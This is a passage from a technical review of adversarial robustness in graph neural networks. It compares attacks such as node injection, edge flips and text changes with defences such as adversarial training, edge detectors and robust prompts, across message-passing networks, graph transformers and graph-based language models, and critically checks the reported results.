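| Model | All test nodes, clean | All test nodes, attacked | Few edges, clean | Few edges, attacked |
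|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph attention network (GAT) | 68.0% | 56.6% | 59.9% | 42.4% |
| GAT with adversarial training | 67.9% | 67.7% | 59.7% | 59.5% |
| R-GCN | 65.9% | 62.0% | 58.5% | 56.1% |
| R-GCN with adversarial training | 65.8% | 63.6% | 58.1% | 56.8% |
| TAGCN with adversarial training | 67.1% | 57.2% | 59.6% | 49.6% |

Adversarial training made the GAT almost immune to the attack and barely reduced its clean accuracy. Against edge changes, a GAT had done only about as well as a GCN. One possible reason is that an injected node has artificial features, which attention can learn to recognise, whereas a false edge leads to a genuine paper. The adversarially trained TAGCN still lost ten points, so neither adversarial training nor flexible message passing guarantees robustness to injection.

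Zheng and colleagues also injected nodes during training, so the result doesn't show that robustness to edge changes transfers to injected nodes. Gosch and colleagues did not test their edge-trained models against injected nodes.

There is a reason to expect only partial transfer from edge changes to node injection: an attacker who injects a node can choose its features. The earlier model gives a weight of $w$ to a node's own evidence and $1-w$ to the average of its neighbours. With $w=0.7$, the node with evidence 0.2 and two neighbours at 0.5 keeps its correct prediction when an attacker adds an edge to a node at −2.0. If −2.0 is the lowest evidence in the training graph, training on edge changes never includes a more harmful neighbour. An injected neighbour can have lower evidence, and anything below −2.4 changes the prediction. Restricting the range of injected features, as the benchmark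 does, limits the attacker's advantage but may not remove it.

### Feature changes and poisoning

Robustness to edge changes may even make a model more vulnerable to feature changes. Against the false edge in the last example, $w$ has to be above 0.625. Now suppose the attacker leaves the edges alone and lowers the node's own evidence from 0.2 to −0.3. The score becomes

$$-0.3\,w + 0.5\,(1-w)$$

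which is positive only if $w$ is below 0.625. No single weight protects the node against both attacks. Training on edge changes pushes the weight up, and training on changes to a node's own features would push it down.

Research on intrusion detection fits this reasoning. According to Galli and colleagues, several studies have found GNN detectors relatively robust to feature changes because they rely on a node's neighbourhood. A defence that makes a model rely less on neighbouring nodes could weaken this protection. Gosch and colleagues tested only edge attacks, so the size of the effect on their models is unknown. Deng, Feng and their colleagues trained on feature changes, so their results don't show the size of the effect either.

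Poisoning requires a different approach, since the defender has no clean graph to start from. Gosch and colleagues did not test their models against poisoning. In *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024; not the group that proposed spectral adversarial training) address both evasion and poisoning, but use a separate defence for poisoning. The defence first trains an MLP, which does not use the poisoned edges, on the labelled nodes. It then gives pseudo-labels to the test nodes where the MLP is most confident, removes all edges between training and test nodes, and trains a GNN with these pseudo-labels.

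This works because strong poisoning attacks concentrate their changes on the few labelled nodes. On Cora, 81% of the clean edges join two test nodes, compared with fewer than 1% of the changes made by the Mettack poisoning attack with a 10% budget. An attacker who knows about the defence can spread the changes over the whole graph, but Li and colleagues found that this weakens the attack. With a 20% budget, an undefended GCN's accuracy was 60.3% under the usual version of Mettack and 66.8% under the spread-out version.

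### Light training against heavier attacks

Galli and colleagues' intrusion detection study varies both the strength and the kind of attack. After 100 epochs on clean traffic, the detector trained for another 100 epochs on graphs with extra benign flows. The intensity of these changes rose from 1 to 5, increasing by 1 every 20 epochs. In the test, compromised machines opened as many as 20 benign or malicious connections to random machines, or the attacker added up to 1,000 new nodes.

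The hardened detectors did better than the ordinary ones in nearly all the tests, including those with the heaviest attacks. Galli and colleagues conclude that training with light changes prepares a detector for more severe ones. But the training and test attacks are measured on different scales. Intensity in training sets how many benign flows the method copies across the whole training set, while intensity in the tests is the number of connections or nodes the attacker adds. A training intensity of 5 is therefore not necessarily a lighter attack than 20 added connections.

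For the Menti botnet, the best case, the ordinary detector found every malicious flow when there was no attack. The reported average detection rates must leave out that test, because including it would have raised the ordinary detector's average over six tests to at least 0.167, and the reported average is 0.027. The hardened detector averaged 0.926 over the five attack strengths, so it must have found at least 63% of the malicious flows even in its worst test.

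Transfer between kinds of attack is harder to judge. Although the training added only benign flows, the detectors also improved against malicious connections and new nodes. But new nodes did little harm to the ordinary detector until the attacker added more than 100, and large numbers of malicious connections often made the attack easier to detect because they formed a recognisable pattern. None of the attackers optimised their connections against the detector, so the study provides little evidence of how well it would work against an attacker who did.

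### Detecting false edges

Adversarial training can make a classifier keep labels that no longer fit the changed graph. To avoid this, Li and colleagues use the attacked edges to train a detector instead. An altered pixel blends into an image, but a false edge is a separate object, so a defender who recognises it can remove it. Their method, GOOD-AT, works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary GCN on the clean graph and keep its parameters fixed.
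2. Attack it with projected gradient descent and the tanh margin.
3. Describe each edge by the features of its two endpoints and the GCN's outputs for them.
4. Train a small neural network to distinguish the attack's edges from the original ones.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new attacks to obtain 5 to 20 detectors.
6. Before classifying the nodes of a new graph, remove every edge that at least one detector flags.

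The attack rounds its result randomly, so each detector learns from somewhat different edges. The rule in the last step catches more false edges but could also delete many genuine ones. If each of 20 detectors wrongly flagged 1% of genuine edges and their mistakes were independent, together they would delete 18% of them. But using 20 detectors instead of five raised clean accuracy on Cora from 84.5% to 85.3%, so such mistakes must be rare or mostly affect the same edges.

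The detectors can't restore an edge that an attacker has deleted. This is a minor weakness when added edges cause most of the damage, but it could matter for a node that depends on a single genuine neighbour.

Li and colleagues used three attacks against GOOD-AT on Cora. The first ignores the detectors. The second, the resampling attack, discards any edge a detector would flag and draws another. The third, the regularised attack, includes the detectors' outputs in its loss.

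| Budget | GCN, ordinary attack | GOOD-AT, ordinary attack | GOOD-AT, resampling | GOOD-AT, regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 78.3% | 84.3% | 82.6% | 82.9% |
| 9% | 72.2% | 82.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% |
| 15% | 66.4% | 81.6% | 76.5% | 78.6% |

The defence also remained accurate under attacks it had not trained on. With a 15% budget, its accuracy was 82.0% under PR-BCD and 83.2% under the greedy version. Li and colleagues suspect that different attacks find similar edges. This is plausible for these three attacks, which all use gradients. A gradient-free attack such as EvA would be a harder test.

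They also propose that attackers face a trade-off because the most harmful edges are the easiest to detect. The results for resampling are consistent with this. But the attack optimises the edge changes without considering the detectors, then discards the changes that the detectors would flag. An attacker who excluded detectable edges from the start could use the whole search to find the most harmful edges among the rest.

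These adaptive tests were transductive, so the detectors could have memorised some of the test nodes' genuine edges. In an inductive test on new nodes with a 10% budget, GOOD-AT still reached 76.0% on Cora and 69.2% on Citeseer, compared with 67.2% and 62.3% for Soft Median and 59.3% and 49.8% for a GCN. However, the attacker in that test ignored the detectors, so none of these tests combined an adaptive attack with new nodes.

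Some of the numbers are also hard to reconcile. In a separate comparison under the ordinary attack on Cora, GOOD-AT's best accuracy at a 15% budget was 76.8%, almost five points below the figure in the table. It is also unclear what the inductive budget measures. If it is 10% of all edges, as the paper generally defines it, the attacker could make about 500 changes to mislead about 250 test papers. Gosch and colleagues lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora to almost the same level with about 50 changes, so either the paper's attack was weak or its budget was smaller than 10% of all edges. GOOD-AT's results are therefore not directly comparable with those of the adversarially trained GPRGNN.

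GOOD-AT has only been tested on small graphs, and Li and colleagues did not consider feature changes. *GPromptShield* (2026), a paper on adapting pre-trained graph models, presents their idea as an alternative to relying on hand-picked signs of an attack, such as dissimilar neighbours, which an informed attacker can avoid.

### Training against several attacks

The obvious way to prepare for several attackers is to include all of them in the inner maximisation:

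$$\min_\theta\ \max_k\ \max_{\tilde{G}\in B_k(G)}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell\left(f_\theta(\tilde{G})_i,\ y_i\right)$$

Here $B_k(G)$ is the perturbation set of attacker $k$. At each training step, the algorithm runs every attack and trains on whichever graph gives the highest loss.

When PR-BCD and LR-BCD have the same global budget, this objective is the same as that of PR-BCD alone, because PR-BCD's perturbation set contains LR-BCD's. Running both attacks could still help in practice, since each search misses harmful graphs that the other finds. Adding node injection or feature changes enlarges the perturbation set, and the extra searches make training slower. Training may also have to compromise between defences that need opposite changes to the model, as in the example where no value of $w$ worked against both attacks.

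According to *A Survey of Out-of-distribution Generalization for Graph Machine Learning* (2024), *IDEA* (2023) learns features whose relation to the label stays the same across attacks. Its training objective encourages this stability for both individual nodes and the graph structure around them. If the model found such features, it would not need to train on every possible attack. The proof that it finds them assumes linear causal relationships, which may not hold in real graphs.

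## Graph transformers and pre-trained graph models

Most of the models discussed so far pass messages along edges and learn all their parameters from the target task. Many newer graph models differ in one of these respects. A graph transformer lets every node draw on every other node, which makes harmful edges harder to search for. Adversarial training can adjust less of a pre-trained model because most of its parameters are already fixed.

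### Attention between all nodes

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, combines its inputs by attention. In a graph transformer, the inputs are nodes. Learned matrices turn the representation of each node $i$ into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, all vectors of length $d$. The node's new representation is the weighted average $\sum_j \alpha_{ij}v_j$ over all nodes in the graph, with

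$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{w_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{w_{ik}}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

These weights don't depend on the edges. Most graph transformers therefore add positional encodings, which are numbers computed from the adjacency matrix that describe where the nodes lie. Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, attacked five models that use the edges in different ways:

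| Model | How the edges enter |
|---|---|
| Graphormer | A learned vector for each node degree and a learned number for each shortest-path distance |
| SAN | Eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian, and separate attention for connected and unconnected pairs |
| GRIT | Probabilities that a random walk leads from one node to another |
| GPS | Eigenvectors of the Laplacian, and a message-passing step in every layer |
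| Polynormer | No positional encoding, but the first layers restrict attention to neighbours |

Some of these encodings change in jumps, so they give a gradient attack no useful gradient. Graphormer adds a number $b_s$ to $w_{ij}$ when nodes $i$ and $j$ are $s$ steps apart. Suppose six nodes form a chain, so its ends are five steps apart. Adding an edge between the ends replaces $b_5$ with $b_1$ for that pair, and two other pairs move from four steps apart to two. If the attack gives the new edge a fractional weight, an ordinary count of steps still treats the edge as either present or absent, so the gradient for the weight is zero.

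Laplacian eigenvectors can change sharply even when an edge's weight barely changes. If four nodes are joined in two separate pairs, 1–2 and 3–4, the Laplacian has the eigenvalue 0 twice, so the choice of eigenvectors is partly arbitrary, and an algorithm may return (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) as the first one. With an added edge of tiny weight between nodes 2 and 3, the first eigenvector must be about (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) or its negative. When two eigenvalues are close but not equal, the gradient is unstable, as it was for SVD-GCN.

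Random-walk probabilities change smoothly with edge weight, so they avoid this problem. From a node with two neighbours, a random walk takes a new edge of weight $s$ with probability $s/(2+s)$, which rises from 0 to 1/3 as $s$ goes from 0 to 1.

### Smooth versions of the encodings

Foth and colleagues replaced the model's discontinuous components with smooth versions during the search for attacks. They wanted the smooth model to match the original on every graph whose edges are either fully present or absent, to change continuously between such graphs, and to need little extra computation.

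For Graphormer, the method interpolates between the table entries. A node with degree 2.3 gets 70% of the vector for degree 2 and 30% of the vector for degree 3. To compute distances, the method gives an edge of weight $s$ the length $1/s$, so weaker edges are longer. In the chain of six nodes, a new edge of weight 0.4 between the ends has length 2.5, so the ends receive the average of $b_2$ and $b_3$.

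This solves only part of the problem. Below a weight of 0.2, the new edge is longer than the existing five-step path, so it doesn't affect any distance. PR-BCD starts new candidate edges at weights near zero, where the distance term gives no gradient for adding this edge, although the degree term does. Deleting an edge has an effect from the start because its length begins to grow immediately. In tests on Graphormer, each relaxation on its own still produced a stronger attack than random changes, and using both was not always better than using one.

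SAN applies one attention mechanism to connected pairs and another to unconnected ones. The smooth version includes every pair in both, with weights

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{p_{ij}\,e^{w_{ij}}}{\sum_k p_{ik}\,e^{w_{ik}}}$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the edge weight in the first mechanism and 1 minus the edge weight in the second. A pair with a whole edge then counts only in the first, as in the real model. Polynormer's local attention gets the same treatment.

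For the spectrum, Foth and colleagues use a first-order approximation. If $\lambda_i$ and $u_i$ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the clean Laplacian and $\delta L$ is the change to it, then

$$\tilde{\lambda}_i \approx \lambda_i + u_i^{\top}\delta L\,u_i, \qquad \tilde{u}_i \approx u_i + \sum_{j:\,\lambda_j\neq\lambda_i}\frac{u_j^{\top}\delta L\,u_i}{\lambda_i-\lambda_j}\,u_j$$

When an eigenvalue is repeated, they first choose the eigenvectors that the change would single out, which removes the jump. But the approximation is accurate only for small changes, and flipping a whole edge is not a small change. The smooth SAN and GPS can therefore differ from the real models on an attacked graph, contrary to the first aim. GRIT needs only fractional edge weights and degrees.

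### Many separate graphs

Three of the four datasets in the study involve graph classification, in which each example is a whole graph with a single label. The training objective then resembles the one for images:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{\tilde{G}_i\in B(G_i)} \ell\left(f_\theta(\tilde{G}_i),\ y_i\right)$$

The maximum is inside the sum again because changing one graph has no effect on the others. Each graph has its own budget, so the attack can't use up a shared budget on graphs the model already misclassifies. The test graphs are separate from the training graphs, so memorising clean training graphs gives no protection. Size is also less of a problem. A graph of 58 nodes has 1,653 node pairs, compared with 3.7 million in Cora, so an attacker can try flipping each pair in turn.

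The search must still end with whole edges, and gradients can give a poor estimate of their effect. It also remains uncertain whether a change preserves the label, which may be harder to determine for some whole graphs than for nodes. For example, changing one bond in a molecule produces a different substance, which may have different properties.

Foth and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their fake-news datasets, where each graph is a tree that shows how users retweeted a news article. The attacker may attach only real users from other trees, so the article stays the same and its label remains correct. Because the added users are real, the attacker also doesn't have to invent features for them.

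A node that may or may not join the graph needs a smooth treatment as well. Foth and colleagues estimate the probability $p_i$ that node $i$ belongs to the graph by repeating

$$p_i \leftarrow 1 - \prod_{j}\left(1-\tilde{A}_{ij}\,p_j\right)$$

for a few rounds, starting from 1 for every node. Here $\tilde{A}_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge between $i$ and its neighbour $j$. The probabilities then scale the attention that each node receives and its contribution to the final representation of the graph.

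### How fragile graph transformers are

The other graph classification task uses Reddit discussions without node features. The fourth dataset, CLUSTER, is for node classification, and models are tested on graphs not seen in training. Each of its 12,000 synthetic graphs has six groups of nodes, with one labelled node per group. The model has to assign the other nodes to groups.

The next table shows accuracy on CLUSTER after changes to 1% of the edges, and on the fake-news dataset gossipcop after node injection with a 10% budget. The adaptive figures are for the most damaging combination of relaxations that Foth and colleagues tried.

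| Model | CLUSTER, clean | Random changes | Adaptive attack | Gossipcop, clean | Random injection | Adaptive injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphormer | 77.9% | 66.5% | 46.8% | 98.0% | 61.5% | 38.0% |
| GRIT | 79.0% | 69.1% | 44.1% | 98.0% | 76.0% | 34.5% |
| SAN | 76.1% | 65.7% | 53.9% | 98.0% | 87.5% | 89.5% |

(The paper lists these gossipcop figures for GRIT under the other fake-news dataset, politifact, but the clean accuracies of the other models suggest that it swapped the two columns.)

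An average gossipcop tree has 58 nodes and 57 edges, so a 10% budget allows about six changes. Even a 2% budget, about one added user per tree, could halve a model's accuracy. On CLUSTER, part of the fragility comes from the task. The attack concentrated on the labelled nodes, and when Foth and colleagues protected the edges at those nodes, Graphormer kept 60.0% accuracy and GRIT 65.3%.

Foth and colleagues describe SAN as surprisingly robust to node injection. But on gossipcop, the random baseline did slightly more damage to it than any version of the gradient attack. The difference is only one of the 50 test graphs, but an informed attack should clearly beat chance. On the Reddit graphs, changes computed on a GCN also damaged SAN more than the adaptive attack did. Both results are warning signs of misleading gradients, so SAN may be much less robust than it appears. Foth and colleagues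 suspect that the spectral approximation adds noise.

Graph transformers trained in the ordinary way are not consistently more or less robust than message-passing networks. Under small attacks on the CLUSTER dataset, graph transformers kept higher accuracy, partly because their clean accuracy was higher to begin with. On the fake-news graphs, a GCN was considerably more robust than some of the graph transformers.

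### Adversarial training of a graph transformer

Foth and colleagues then trained Graphormer, one of the most fragile models, against node injection. They adapted "free" adversarial training, a method from image classification that uses each batch of examples several times:

1. Take a batch of training graphs and start with no changes.
2. For each graph, take one PR-BCD step and draw a graph with whole edges from the resulting weights.
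3. Update the model once to lower the average loss on these graphs.
4. Return to step 2 with the same batch, and let the attack continue from where it stopped. Move to a new batch after four to six rounds.

The number of passes through the data falls accordingly, so the total number of updates stays the same. Even so, the method takes far more computation than ordinary training. The attack has to handle the graphs in a batch one at a time, and the method runs the model at least $2|B|$ times as often for a batch of $|B|$ graphs. It also has to recompute the positional encodings for every changed graph, while ordinary training can compute them once in advance.

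Adversarial training made Graphormer much more robust on both fake-news datasets. It was then far more robust than an adversarially trained GCN, which gained little. Foth and colleagues plot these results as curves but give no numbers for the gain, and they do not discuss any loss of clean accuracy.

They see this as support for Gosch and colleagues' explanation for learnable diffusion, that adversarial training works only if a model can adjust how its nodes exchange information. However, the graph attention network can adjust its weights too, and Gosch and colleagues found it no more robust than a GCN after training on false edges. Training the attention network on injected nodes, by contrast, made it almost immune to injected nodes. Graphormer's gain also comes from a test with injected nodes, so it may not extend to false edges between existing nodes.

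The attention network may have learned to recognise the artificial features of injected nodes. Graphormer could not have done this, because the users added to the retweet trees were real. Graphormer may instead have learned to rely more on the article and less on the users who shared it. Testing a model that classifies the article alone would show how much of the robustness comes from this shift.

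The experiments are also small. Politifact has 314 graphs, only about 63 of them for training, and the study ran each attack on 50 test graphs. During training, an attack takes at most six steps, compared with 125 in the main tests. A search without gradients, such as EvA, would be feasible on graphs this small and would show whether Graphormer had merely learned to produce misleading gradients for the relaxed attack.

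### Training a prompt against attacks

A pre-trained graph model first learns general patterns from a large collection of unlabelled graphs. The user then adapts it to a task with few labels, often by training a small set of extra numbers while the main network stays fixed. These numbers may form a prompt, for example, which the model adds to the node features.

Zhang, Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Robust Graph Fine-Tuning with Adversarial Graph Prompting*, train the prompt adversarially. Their objective is

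$$\min_{\mathcal{P}}\ \max_{E_x\in C_x,\ E_a\in C_a} L\left(f(X+E_x,\ A+E_a;\ \Theta^*,\ \mathcal{P}),\ Y\right)$$

where $\Theta^*$ stands for the fixed parameters, $\mathcal{P}$ for the prompts, and $E_x$ and $E_a$ for the changes to features and edges. Each feature may change by at most $\epsilon$, and the number of edge flips may not exceed a fraction $r$ of the edges. The outer problem adjusts only the prompts and a final classifier.

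A small network computes the prompt for each layer $l$ from that layer's node representations $X^{(l)}$:

$$P^{(l)} = \mathrm{BatchNorm}\left(\sigma\left(X^{(l)}W_d^{(l)}\right)W_u^{(l)}\right)$$

It compresses 300 numbers per node to 64 and expands them again, so it has only 2.6% as many trainable parameters as full fine-tuning.

After 30 epochs on clean graphs, each iteration works as follows:

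1. Start with small random changes to the features and no edge flips.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss through the prompted model. Move each feature by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, and move the edge variables along their gradient.
3. Pull the feature changes back within $\epsilon$, and set all but the largest edge variables to zero.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then draw whole edge flips from the remaining variables.
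5. Update the prompts to lower the loss on the attacked graph, the loss on the clean graph and the difference between the two predictions.

Keeping only as many edge variables as the budget allows ensures that the random draw stays within it. The printed formula for limiting the feature changes, $\min(-\epsilon, \max(E_x,\epsilon))$, must be a mistake because it always gives $-\epsilon$. The minimum and maximum should be swapped.

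#### Results on molecules

Zhang and colleagues adapted a network pre-trained on two million molecules to seven datasets, with tasks such as predicting toxicity, and tested it on molecules held out from training. The table shows the average ROC-AUC, on which random guessing would score 50%. The edge attack changed up to 40% of the edges, and the combined attack also changed the features.

| Method | Clean | Edge attack | Combined attack |
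|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 71.9% | 64.4% | 57.4% |
| Ordinary prompt (GPF) | 71.4% | 64.4% | 53.6% |
| Adversarial prompt | 73.3% | 72.4% | 68.9% |

The adversarial prompt had the best averages in all three columns, with no loss on clean molecules. None of the other methods used adversarial training, so the table doesn't show that applying it to a prompt works better than applying it to the full network.

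A separate experiment isolates the effect of the attacks. On the dataset BACE, prompts trained only on clean molecules scored 81.5% without an attack and 54.5% with one. Prompts trained only on attacked molecules scored 78.7% and 77.4%. With all three terms of the loss, the model reached 82.9% and 78.1%. Adversarial training alone thus lowered the clean score by 2.8 points, and adding the other two terms more than reversed this drop.

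The attacks are adaptive in that training computes them through the prompt, and the tests use the same family of attacks. But each test attack takes only ten steps, and some appear to have failed. On the HIV dataset, the model trained against edge attacks had a ROC-AUC of 77.5% on clean molecules and 79.6% on attacked ones. If the attack had pushed every molecule's score in the wrong direction, ROC-AUC could not have risen.

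One possible reason is that the attack uses the true label to choose its edge flips. Flips meant to make an active molecule look inactive may differ systematically from flips in the other direction, and a model trained on many of them could learn to recognise the label from the flips. Testing the model on random flips, attacks computed on another model and a gradient-free search would help check this. The gradient-free search would take little compute, because an average BACE molecule has 34 atoms and so only 561 pairs of atoms.

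The 40% budget is also a problem, because it lets the attacker change about 15 of the roughly 37 bonds in an average BACE molecule. There is little reason to think the resulting molecule would keep its label, if it could exist at all. Foth and colleagues left molecules out of their study because attacks on them have little practical relevance.

#### A proof that prompts can cancel an attack

Zhang and colleagues also prove that suitable prompts can undo any change to the features and edges. For an edge change $E_a$ alone, the prompt in their proof is

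$$P^{(l)} = -\tilde{A}^{-1}E_a X^{(l)}$$

where $\tilde{A}$ here is the attacked adjacency matrix with a multiple of the identity added. This inverse does not always exist. If the multiple is 1, two joined nodes give a matrix of four ones, which has no inverse.

More importantly, the formula contains $E_a$, which the defender doesn't know. The first prompt in the actual model depends only on a node's own features. Suppose a layer adds a node's evidence to its neighbours' evidence, and a class-A node has evidence 0.2, two genuine neighbours at 0.5 and one false neighbour at −2.0. A prompt of 2.0 restores the sum from −0.8 to its clean value of 1.2. But a class-B node with the same features and two genuine neighbours at −0.5 would get the same prompt, which would also raise its sum from −0.8 to 1.2 and make the prediction wrong.

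*GPromptShield*, which offers a similar proof, uses different prompts for nodes with few edges, nodes with dissimilar neighbours and nodes with edges that a trained detector flags. It addresses poisoned graphs with five or ten labelled nodes per class. With five labels per class on Cora and 25% of the edges changed by Mettack, one version had an accuracy of 62.5%, compared with 38.8% for an ordinary prompt on the same pre-trained model. The attacks that the paper calls adaptive are transfer attacks for this defence, because Mujkanovic and colleagues designed them against SVD-GCN, GRAND, GNNGuard and Jaccard-GCN, and none targets the prompts.

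### Graphs with text and language models

In many graphs, each node comes with text, such as a paper's abstract or a product description, and an attacker can change this text as well as the edges. A language model can turn the text into features for an ordinary GNN, or it can read the text together with a representation of the node's neighbourhood and predict the node's class itself. Models of the second kind are often called GraphLLMs.

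In *TrustGLM*, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested three GraphLLMs. One of them, LLaGA, reads a sequence of neighbour representations. On Cora, replacing a few words with similar ones lowered LLaGA's accuracy from 87.8% to 46.7%, and changing edges with Nettack instead lowered it to 50.0%. Because querying a large language model repeatedly takes a lot of compute, they computed the edge changes on a GCN and then applied them to the GraphLLMs. An attack computed on LLaGA itself could lower its accuracy further.

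They also tested adversarial training on two of the models, with either a one-step attack or projected gradient descent (PGD). GraphPrompter, the second model, feeds a GNN's output into a language model. The table shows accuracies on Cora.

| Model and training | No attack | Nettack | PR-BCD, whole test set | PR-BCD, single nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaGA, ordinary | 87.8% | 50.0% | 74.9% | 62.2% |
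| LLaGA, one-step | 88.8% | 47.6% | 74.5% | 59.2% |
| LLaGA, PGD | 88.2% | 36.5% | 73.4% | 62.6% |
| GraphPrompter, ordinary | 67.7% | 60.5% | 64.9% | 60.5% |
| GraphPrompter, one-step | 72.7% | 62.6% | 69.2% | 65.1% |
| GraphPrompter, PGD | 70.7% | 66.1% | 68.3% | 65.7% |

Adversarial training did not protect LLaGA, and PGD training made it far more vulnerable to Nettack. GraphPrompter became more accurate under every attack, but also on the clean graph. With one-step training, its accuracy rose more on the clean graph than under any attack, which looks more like regularisation than defence. PGD training did, however, reduce GraphPrompter's accuracy loss under Nettack from 7.2 points to 4.6.

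The training perturbations probably explain much of this. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues describe them as edge flips, but in their experiments they added continuous noise to the graph representations that enter LLaGA's projector, a small network that translates them for the language model. For GraphPrompter, they added the noise to the GNN's input. Neither model was trained on false neighbours. Training could change only the projector in LLaGA, and only the projector and the GNN in GraphPrompter. On a graph of Amazon products, one-step training lowered the accuracy of both models considerably.

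Training on altered text worked better. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues attacked the training texts once, added the successful changes to the training data and then tested the models against the same kind of attack. On Cora, accuracy under attack rose from 46.7% to 67.9% for LLaGA and from 41.5% to 49.8% for GraphPrompter. Because the altered texts stayed the same throughout training, this is data augmentation rather than a min-max method. A new attack aimed at the trained model's weaknesses could be more successful.

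In *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning*, Lei, Yi and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary GNNs, robust GNNs and GraphLLMs on ten datasets and found a trade-off between robustness to text changes and robustness to edge changes. This fits the earlier example, in which a node needed more weight on its own evidence to withstand false edges and less to withstand false features. They also found that the GNNs' results depended heavily on the language model used to encode the text, and that GraphLLMs were especially vulnerable to corrupted training data. They propose a training method, SFT-auto, to make a single model robust to both text and edge changes.

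Better text features can provide some protection without adversarial training. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) found that GNNs with language-model features were robust to altered text. On PubMed, the most robust encoders also separated the classes most clearly.

Attacks that plan changes to text and edges together are harder to resist. *S-GAP* (2026) combines them so that a new link and the altered wording support the same false impression. Across four datasets and three GraphLLMs, its success rate averaged 7.02% higher than the strongest earlier attacks. In *Towards Robust Text-Attributed Federated Graph Learning*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2026) use adversarial training against combined changes when several organisations train a shared model without pooling their graphs. Each organisation trains against attacks on its own data, and the central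 server accounts for robustness when it merges the results. They report consistent gains on five datasets.
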